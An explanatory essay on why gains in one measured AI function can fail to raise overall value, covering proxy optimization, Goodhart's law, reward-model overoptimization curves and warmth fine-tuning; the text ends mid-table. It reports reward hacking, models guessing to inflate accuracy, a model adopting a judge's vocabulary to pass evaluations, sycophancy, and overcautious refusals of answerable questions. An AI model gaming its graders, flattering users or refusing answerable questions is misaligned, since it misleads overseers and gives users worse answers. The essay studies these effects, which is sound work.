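# When an AI system improves at one function but not overall

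## What is the difference between improving one function of an AI system and improving the system overall?

Developers and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly judge a system one task at a time. They count the programming problems it solves or the factual questions it answers correctly, or they ask users how warm its replies sound. A better result on one task does not necessarily mean that the people who use the system or are affected by it are better off. The same update may introduce new mistakes, and a real gain may end up benefiting no one.

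In a hypothetical example, a company runs an assistant that answers customers' requests and passes the ones it cannot handle to staff. The company then replaces the assistant with a newer version.

| Per 1,000 requests | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 600 | 660 |
| Answered wrongly | 50 | 90 |
| Handed to staff | 350 | 250 |

The new assistant resolves 10% more requests, which is what the company set out to improve, but it can still leave the company slightly worse off. Suppose the company counts each resolved request as +1, each handover as 0, and each wrong answer as −2 because someone has to find the mistake and make up for it. The old assistant is then worth 600 − 2 × 50 = 500 and the new one 660 − 2 × 90 = 480.

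Which assistant is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer subtracts c from an assistant's value, the old assistant is worth 600 − 50c and the new one is worth 660 − 90c. The two are equal at c = 1.5, and the new assistant is better when c is lower.

Most of the difference between the two assistants comes from the 100 requests that the old one passed to staff and the new one answers. It gets 60 of them right and 40 wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) gives a general rule for this kind of scoring. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses k and declining scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore does at least as well as declining only when p is at least k/(k + 1). With k = 2 the threshold is about 67%, so the extra answers, at 60%, lower the total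 score. With k = 1.5 the threshold is 60%, and they break even.

### Function, score and net value

A *function* is one specific thing an AI system does, such as resolving customer requests or fixing software bugs. The term is narrower than "capabilities", which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* defines as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them.

A *per-function score* measures how well, or how much, the system performs one function. The score can understate or overstate the system's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that a system may fail a test although it has the underlying competence. A system may also do well on a test that is easier than the actual work. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave 15 leading language models the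 same instructions either all at once or over several turns of conversation. Across six tasks, performance was about 39% lower, in relative terms, when the instructions came in pieces. A score from the all-at-once version would therefore be a poor guide to how well a system serves a user who works out what she wants during the conversation.

*Net value* is the benefits of using a system minus its harms and costs, for stated people, over a stated period, against a stated alternative. Take away any of those three specifications and the quantity has no definite size, and often no definite sign. The invented company can serve again:

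- **The alternative.** If the company would otherwise send all 1,000 requests to staff, which scores 0, the new assistant is worth +480. Against the old assistant it is worth −20.
- **The people.** Customers may not mind a handover, but the company pays for the staff's time. If each handover costs the company more than 0.2, the 100 handovers it saves outweigh the loss of 20, and the new assistant comes out ahead.
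- **The period.** Suppose that only half of the wrong answers come to light in the first month. A review at that point would put the old assistant at 550 and the new one at 570, and the order reverses once the remaining mistakes surface.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says evaluators should compare the expected path under adoption with a credible path without it, or with the best alternative, over the relevant time horizons, and identify who gains and who loses. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) express this idea as a formula. They define the utility of an AI system as U = C_after − C_before, where C is a list of indicators of a person's ability to reach a goal, such as decision quality or retention of what they have learned. They compute U separately for each kind of user, goal, setting and time horizon.

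The result depends heavily on what "before" means in that formula. An evaluator can measure assistance by comparing a programmer who has the tool with the same programmer working without it at the same moment. To measure learning or loss of skill, the evaluator can compare her ability after months of use with her ability before she first used the tool. The same tool may well score positive on the first comparison and negative on the second. Net value is also somewhat broader than this utility, since it includes costs such as licence fees, which have no obvious place in a list of a person's abilities.

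Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the point with a hypothetical organisation deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a score of 89% on pass@k, the share of programming problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and says that engineers close their tickets 32% faster. Mondal and Bhardwaj then assume a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. These utilities are not measured, but they show why "the value for engineers" is an incomplete phrase. Without security review, and with every engineer counted equally, the total is positive only if there are more than three senior engineers for every four junior engineers.

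One objection is that an analyst who is free to choose the people, goals and indicators can choose them to get a particular result. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the designers of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) also make such choices, without stating them, and propose that evaluators register theirs in advance. This seems right but does not fully answer the objection. Registration lets readers see which choices produced a result, but two careful analysts may still register different ones.

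### Four sources of a gap

A per-function score can rise by more than net value does for four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

*Score inflation* occurs when a score rises by more than the function it measures has improved. A model that starts guessing birthdays it hasn't learned will sometimes be right, so its score will rise even though it has learned no new birthdays.

The birthday case comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which also reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but its wrong-answer rate is 49 points higher, so it falls behind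 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a comparison that favors its newer model, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

Many test designers leave errors out of the main score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, reviews the tests on several popular leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

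*Conversion loss* is the part of a real improvement that never benefits anyone. For example, a coding assistant may halve the time it takes to write a change to a program, but the change still waits just as long for a colleague to review it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues more generally that capability is a potential, and that whether it becomes productivity depends on the organisations, markets and institutions around it. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how large the loss usually is.

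A *side cost* is a loss in another function, or a new harm, that the improvement causes. For example, an assistant that writes a junior programmer's code may finish the work sooner but leave the programmer less able to do it alone. The 40 extra wrong answers in the customer-request example are also a side cost if they happened because the company pushed the assistant to hand over fewer requests.

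*Overshoot* means raising a function beyond the level at which it contributes most to net value. An assistant that becomes more and more careful will at some point decline questions it could have answered well. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, found something similar in trial runs of commercial products that answer questions from a customer's own documents, including one their company sells. In a third of that product's failures, the system had declined to answer even though the answer was in the text it had just retrieved. This shows that the system was too cautious in some cases, but not that less caution overall would have been better, since a setting that recovers those answers might also let through more wrong ones.

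The four can occur together. For example, a model that has learned to guess has an inflated accuracy score, and its wrong guesses have the side effect of harming people who act on them.

### Value when several functions move

Let x1, x2, ..., xn be the levels of a system's functions, and let V(x1, ..., xn) be its net value to a given group of people, over a given period, compared with a given alternative. Scores only estimate the levels. Score inflation therefore raises the estimate of x1 but leaves x1 itself, and so V, roughly unchanged.

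Suppose one function of an AI system improves and the others stay fixed. The system's overall value, V, may rise, which is what people usually assume when they read that a model has got better at something. V may also stay the same. If an assistant already replies within half a second, replying within a tenth of a second probably changes nothing for the customer. A bottleneck elsewhere in the organisation can also keep V from rising. Finally, V may fall, which means that the function's level, x1, has passed the point where V peaks, and that this point is below the highest level developers could reach.

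The other functions usually change too, because developers retrain or reconfigure the whole system. For small changes, the change in V is roughly the sum of the changes in each function, each multiplied by the value of one more unit of that function. In the customer-request example the sum is exact: 60 more resolved requests at +1 each and 40 more wrong answers at −2 each give −20. Resolving one more request was always worth +1, so the company never had too much of that function. It has reason to find the cause of the 40 additional wrong answers, not to make the new assistant resolve fewer requests. In a case of overshoot, the company should instead turn down the function itself.

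When one function improves, other functions can also improve. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial products that look up documents before answering, and a language model without documents, on 1,000 factual questions, each asked three times. The model was right 28.6% of the time and wrong about 56% of the time. The products were right in 87% to 97% of cases and wrong in only 2% to 3%. Because they gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the products score better than the model however heavily wrong answers are penalised.

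Of the three products, Google's had the highest accuracy, at 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, and it almost never declined to answer. It was also wrong more often, in about 3.0% of cases against 1.9%. On these figures alone, Google's product is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one, and OpenAI's is better if the penalty is higher. In their scoring, do Rosario and colleagues set the penalty at 4 times the credit. They also penalised any answer, even a correct one, to 18 questions that the documents did not cover, reasoning that customers buy such a product to answer from their documents or not at all. With this scoring, OpenAI's product came first with 0.862, Google's second with 0.793, and the researchers' own company's product third. The difference between the first two narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical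 significance.

Published rankings of general-purpose models show both patterns. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, reports accuracy on a large set of knowledge questions alongside a net score. The net score adds 1 for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on the net score, with 20 points against 33 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In its September rankings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first on accuracy, at 67%, and one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the net score, 43 to 44. The best accuracy had risen by 10 points and the best net score by 11, so greater knowledge and fewer errors went together at the top of the table, at least when a wrong answer subtracts no more than a right one adds.

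Improving one function of an AI system does not reliably improve its other functions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. A large gain in one function is therefore weak evidence about another that no one has measured.

### The same distinction in the debate on human enhancement

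In debates about what it means to enhance a human being, philosophers have distinguished enhancing one capacity, such as vision, from enhancing a person's life. *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) traces this distinction to a 2011 text by Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane. The clearest statement of it is in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014), which contrasts two definitions. On the *functional-augmentative* definition, an intervention enhances a person if it increases the ability of some capacity to do what it normally does, for example by giving the person more memory, attention or alertness. On the *welfarist* definition, which the paper defends, a change in a person's biology or psychology is an enhancement if it raises that person's chances of leading a good life in the given circumstances.

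The functional-augmentative and welfarist definitions of enhancement agree when more of a capacity makes for a better life. They disagree when less would be better, and Earp and colleagues argue that such cases exist, using memory and empathy as examples. Most people would be glad to remember more, but a soldier may be better off if a drug dulls the emotional force of wartime memories, and people with an extreme memory for their own past can find that it interferes with ordinary life. Someone with a great deal of empathy may attend to other people's feelings at the expense of her own basic needs, and counsellors who work with grief and trauma can become so exhausted by their clients' suffering that they can no longer do the job. A treatment that reduced memory or empathy in these people would be an enhancement under the welfarist definition but the opposite under the functional-augmentative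 one.

Earp and colleagues generalize from such cases that any trait or function probably has a "discrete range of optimal levels" that depends on the circumstances, and that a person above or below that range may be less healthy or less happy as a result. For example, a fight-or-flight response that served people well among predators may now mainly produce anxiety and strain on the heart. The optimal range also need not match what is normal for the species. A concert performer with ordinary nerves may still play better on beta blockers, which dampen the body's stress reaction.

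The claim is philosophical, and Earp and colleagues make it plausible with examples. They don't measure how well-being varies with empathy or find the level of empathy at which well-being is highest. They also concede that changing a person's surroundings is often better than changing the person. The equivalent for an AI system would be to leave the model unchanged and change which requests the company sends to it.

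Earp and colleagues describe memory and empathy as cases of overshoot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) adds what amount to harmful side effects. Most biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs because they change particular capacities without adapting the rest of the person. A longer life may bring a longer period of frailty, and stronger altruism may weaken a person's ability to look after herself.

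Hirsch objects that defenders of the welfarist definition never say what well-being is. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure, others with the fulfilment of desires, and others with a list of things that are good for anyone, so the same intervention may count as an enhancement under one theory and not under another. She concludes that the definition fails as a shared one, although it draws attention to something that matters in judging an intervention. The same objection applies to "net value". An evaluator of a customer-service assistant can answer part of it by naming the outcomes that count, such as hours of staff time or the number of wrong bills, but choosing those outcomes is still a value judgement.

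The comparison with AI breaks down over whose good is the standard. Under the welfarist definition, it is the good of the person whom the intervention changes. Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, tests this with an imaginary drug called Altruix. A woman takes it to become kinder, and at first both she and the people around her benefit. Then she gives away most of her furniture, her income and a kidney, loses touch with her friends and cries herself to sleep, while strangers around the world continue to benefit from her generosity. On the welfarist account, the drug is disabling. Zohny accepts that verdict because a person considering the drug most needs to know that it will ruin her life. He does not deny that a society might still have good reasons to want such a change. Earp and colleagues likewise allow that something can enhance the individual and be bad overall, for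 example because it leads to greater injustice.

On the ordinary assumption that nothing is good or bad for an AI tool itself, the tool has no welfare of this kind. Its value then lies entirely in its effects on others, which the welfarist definition leaves out. In medicine, "better" means better for the patient by default, but an assistant that handles customer requests has no equivalent default. The company may prefer the version that hands fewer requests to staff, because it pays the staff, while the customers who receive the 40 additional wrong answers may prefer the old version.

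## Why can overall value fall while a measured function keeps rising?

Developers cannot write down everything people want from an AI system, so they tune it towards a shorter list. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what can happen to whatever the list leaves out. In their model the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises whenever any one of them rises. A machine acts for the person by pursuing a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

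Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the model requires the squares of the four levels to add up to no more than 100. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

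To put numbers on this, suppose that the two named attributes start at 1 each and the two unnamed ones at 7 each, and that no attribute can go below 0. If the system uses all the available attention and treats the two named attributes alike, it passes through these states:

| Each named attribute | Each unnamed attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
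| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement quality start out low, so shifting a little attention to them does a lot of good. It peaks when all four attributes are equal. In the last step, the system gains 0.07 on each named attribute and loses 1 on each unnamed one. The system measures revenue and engagement quality perfectly, so their scores are not inflated, and the whole fall in utility comes from losses on the unnamed attributes.

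### When a missing attribute becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles in a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its lowest possible level. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. The argument works for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it names.

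Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that unnamed attributes can fall to their minimum without disastrous results. In the ranking example, the minimum of 0 keeps the loss small. If the system had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, with some attention wasted, its overall value would even have risen, from 12 to 14.1.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below a given level u, however low, whichever attributes the proxy names and whatever method the machine uses. The first is that the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. Where it fails, the machine can push some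 incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from raising it slightly, divided by the resources used to raise it. In the ranking example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). This starts at 0.5 for the named attributes and about 0.07 for the unnamed ones, so moving attention to the named ones raises utility. The sensitivities are equal when both reach level 5, and moving more attention after that lowers utility.

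One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the named attributes correctly. But the machine would have to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed. The rule can also block all improvement. In the ranking example, all the attention is already in use and the named attributes are already balanced, so the system could not change anything.

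The other remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a machine could wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, one that lowers an unnamed attribute only when it must do so to raise a named one. If the proxy includes the attributes that are currently most sensitive, small enough steps raise utility. In the ranking example, the proxy should start with revenue and engagement quality, and the designers should revise it or stop the optimisation when the levels meet at 5. The two remedies can also be combined, so that the machine trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds the rest fixed. This leads to the best possible state. All this requires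 a person who can tell how much each attribute matters at the moment, including the ones that are hard to measure, and a machine slow enough for that person to keep up.

### Naming every attribute is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can still be dangerous when it includes every attribute, because it can get the trade-offs between them wrong. The paper takes up a criticism by Neth, who objected in a 2026 review that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result covers only proxies with missing attributes.

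For such proxies, the worst outcome depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Suppose the possible levels of the attributes are bounded. If people value some state on the frontier at η or less, then some proxy that rises with every attribute leads, under ever stronger optimisation, to a state worth at most η. If people value every state on the frontier above η, no such proxy exists. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With unlucky weights, it ends up serving as many meals as possible and ignoring satisfaction.

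How wrong the weights must be before overall value falls depends on the case. In the ranking example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality ten times too much weight ends with utility of about 15.5, slightly below the starting value of 16. If the weights are off by a factor of less than seven, the system still ends above 16. Rough weights are good enough in this example, but they would not be if neglecting an attribute could do more damage.

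Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent that rates the first three as people do but rates the crash 1.0 will choose the crash if it optimises hard enough. When the range of states is continuous, a proxy of this kind exists however small and however rare the permitted errors are, because the fatal error can be confined to an arbitrarily small region around the worst state.

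These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the proxy in their continuous case is not natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to match human values well. Their result shows that passing the test does not guarantee this, because a test that checks how often two sets of values agree cannot show what happens when a powerful optimiser seeks out the one place where they differ.

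*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how the optimiser's capability affects the outcome. It compares an agent that acts at random with a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary fixed objective defined by outcomes. Random changes to an electricity grid's software would probably do little harm, because a coding agent needs considerable skill even to get a change accepted, but a very capable agent with the wrong goal can rearrange the system completely. Under the paper's assumptions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences to make a sufficiently capable agent safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. Value therefore rises with capability and then falls, much as it does in the ranking example as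 the proxy grows. The argument assumes that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing, which is plausible for extremely capable agents in complex environments but much less so for a model that answers billing questions.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation behind these models in 1975, when he remarked that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). People now usually cite *Goodhart's law* in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

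David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- *Regressional*: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so selecting for the proxy partly selects for the mismatch. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse at ten pages.
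- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. If informative answers happen to be long, padding a poor answer does not make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately games the proxy.

Not all of the mechanisms make value fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the simplest regressional case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed with the same variance and an average of zero, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected true quality of 2, and an answer with a score of 6 has an expected true quality of 3. This kind of error makes the score overstate quality by a growing amount, but expected true quality keeps rising.

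The result changes when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the score as the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak version of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, and the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

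Suppose a program grades answers whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. It grades 999 answers in 1,000 correctly, but a bug gives one in 1,000 a score of 100, regardless of quality. A company generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*.

| Answers generated | Expected true quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
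| 10 | 9.1 |
| 45 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 |

With 45 answers to choose from, the company usually gets a very good one and rarely one that triggers the bug. With 10,000, it almost always keeps an answer that triggers the bug, and those answers are of average quality. The expected score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, but quality falls back to where it started. It would fall further if the answers that trigger the bug were worse than average.

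### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied a standard tuning method in which people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer, then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and checking it against people at every stage would have been very expensive.

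Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-family language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout.

Gao and colleagues measured how much optimisation had taken place using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is to give an answer than the starting model was, averaged over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues write d for its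 square root.

For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score, R, closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is largest where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gain is 1.

| Answers generated | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
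|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 10 answers brings most of the benefit, and the decline beyond the peak is slow. On this curve, the gain would fall back to zero at about 24 million answers. The curve's shape is well supported within the experiment because Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

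For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself step by step to earn higher scores, the formula was

R = d(α − β log d).

The slope of the reinforcement-learning formula is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is at d = 2.72 with a gain of 1.36. The constants differ between the two methods, so the peaks in these invented examples don't show which method is better. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

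Better proxies postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, as the proxy reward model grew, α stayed about the same while β fell, which moves the peak outwards. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies learned almost nothing. Making the language model larger hardly moved the peak, at least for the two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their analysis also supports revising the proxy. If developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model k times along the way, and the constants stay the same, the final gain rises by βd log k.

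Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Models that were allowed to move far from the starting point often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. However, the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three training methods.

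The gold score is a seriously limited stand-in for human value because it comes from a model that learned from people's choices, and people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If the gold model shares this mistake with the proxy, the gold score can keep rising while users get worse answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect this. The gold score also doesn't cover what happens after someone reads the answer. The curves show that a learned proxy can lead away from the standard it imitates, and roughly how the distance grows, but the height of the peak doesn't estimate net value.

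### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They model the true quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, no method can gain more than

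σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. As long as K is small, the limit rises with K. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise it, because the data do not contain enough information to identify better responses. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Adding more data therefore improves safety slowly. If the achievable gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%.

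Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two results are too close to show which formula is right, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were error-free. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, and it again comes from a gold model rather than from people. The experiments selected among sampled responses or reweighted them, and Aouad and colleagues left tests that retrain the language model for later work.

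Their formula sets a ceiling on quality that levels off, which does not by itself make quality fall. Quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because optimization continued to follow a proxy after its high scores had stopped being reliable.

### When value does not fall

The simplest harmless error is a constant one. If a grader gives every answer exactly 3 points too many, the scores are wrong but the ranking is right. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n with such a grader cannot systematically lower true quality as n grows. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the same holds if the grader doubles every score or changes the scale in any other way that preserves the order. Whether errors do harm depends on whether they favour the wrong answers among those that optimisation can reach.

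A proxy can also rank imperfectly and still be safe if its scores properly account for uncertainty. In one of their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response by its expected quality given the data. Choosing the response with the highest score then gives the best quality, on average, that anyone could achieve from those data. An unfamiliar response gets an average score rather than an inflated one. *Embedded Agency* proposes the same approach, Bayesian reasoning, for regressional Goodhart effects, but treats extremal effects as harder to anticipate. The approach depends on correct assumptions about how quality varies, and these are least certain for responses unlike anything in the data.

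Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four shapes that true quality can take as best-of-n and similar methods select more strongly for a proxy:

- it rises throughout;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it falls from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues present the rise and fall of true quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem says only that true quality has at most one turning point. It could therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They use this result to search for the best setting, with an algorithm that compares proxy scores with true scores and stops at the peak.

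The theorem covers any true score that is bounded and never negative, which seems too broad. Suppose true quality is 1 for answers between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The expected quality of best-of-n is then 0.41 with one answer, 0.42 with two, 0.35 with three and 0.63 with a hundred, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if quality changes direction only once as the proxy score rises. This condition reasonably describes many graders, but a developer has to check it before treating the first decline as final.

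The gap between a measured score and overall value can also widen without overall value falling. Wahi reports that in a working product, an automatic change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate for explanations from 23% to 80% because the model had adopted the vocabulary that the judging model preferred. The precision with which it identified defects did not change. The score had become misleading, but these two figures do not show that the system had become worse.

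In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, named attributes can rise without lowering the unnamed ones if resources are going to waste. Improving a named attribute can also happen to improve an unnamed one, as when more accurate answers save staff time. Their theorem describes where unlimited optimisation ends, so a developer who stops early may do so while the proxy and utility are still rising together.

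### A peak that remains when the measurement is perfect

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a better proxy makes value peak later, and a perfect one would remove the peak. With overshoot, improving the proxy neither delays nor removes the peak, because the function's own contribution to value rises and then falls.

Caution in answering questions is a simple case. Suppose an assistant can calculate its exact probability of answering each question correctly, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It answers only when the probability reaches a threshold. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −2, as in the customer-service example.

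| Threshold | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Right answers per 100 questions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| 2/3 | 5.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer measures caution by counting wrong answers, the count is exact and the score improves in every row. But value peaks at a threshold of two-thirds, as the rule k/(k + 1) from the scoring example implies. More comparison data or a larger reward model could not move this peak, so the developer has to choose a level of caution rather than keep increasing it.

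One could object that the proxy is incomplete here too, since it leaves out right answers. If giving right answers counts as a separate function, the loss is a side effect on that function. The right label depends on how one divides a system's work into functions, and there is no single correct division. The remedies still differ. In the ranking example, extra attention from users would let revenue rise without harm, but no extra resource would make caution beyond the best threshold worth having. Some qualities of a conversation, such as the warmth of the replies, may also have a best level, with too much as unwelcome as too little.

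A developer who sees value fall while a score rises can look for the cause in two steps. The first is to measure the function again with a method that was not used in the optimisation. If the new measurement has stopped rising or has fallen, the original score has become a poor proxy for the function, and better data, an improved reward model or an earlier stop should help. If the function has kept improving, the second step is to check the system's other functions. Losses there suggest a harmful side effect, which the developer may be able to repair without giving up the gain. If the other functions have held steady and people still get less out of the system, the function has probably gone past its best level. A weighted average of scores would not show this, because every further increase raises it at the same rate.

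## What has happened when developers pushed one behaviour of a model hard?

Researchers have documented the harmful side effects of warmth more thoroughly than those of most other behaviours. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer, and all five then gave more wrong answers. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability.

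### Warmth and accuracy

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then *fine-tuned* five models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained finished models a little further. One was GPT-4o itself, and the others came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

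Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score to measure whether the wording of the new replies was more typical of a friend than of a stranger, and human raters also found the replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes, using 125 questions about conspiracy theories and 500 questions from each of three other tests.

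| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
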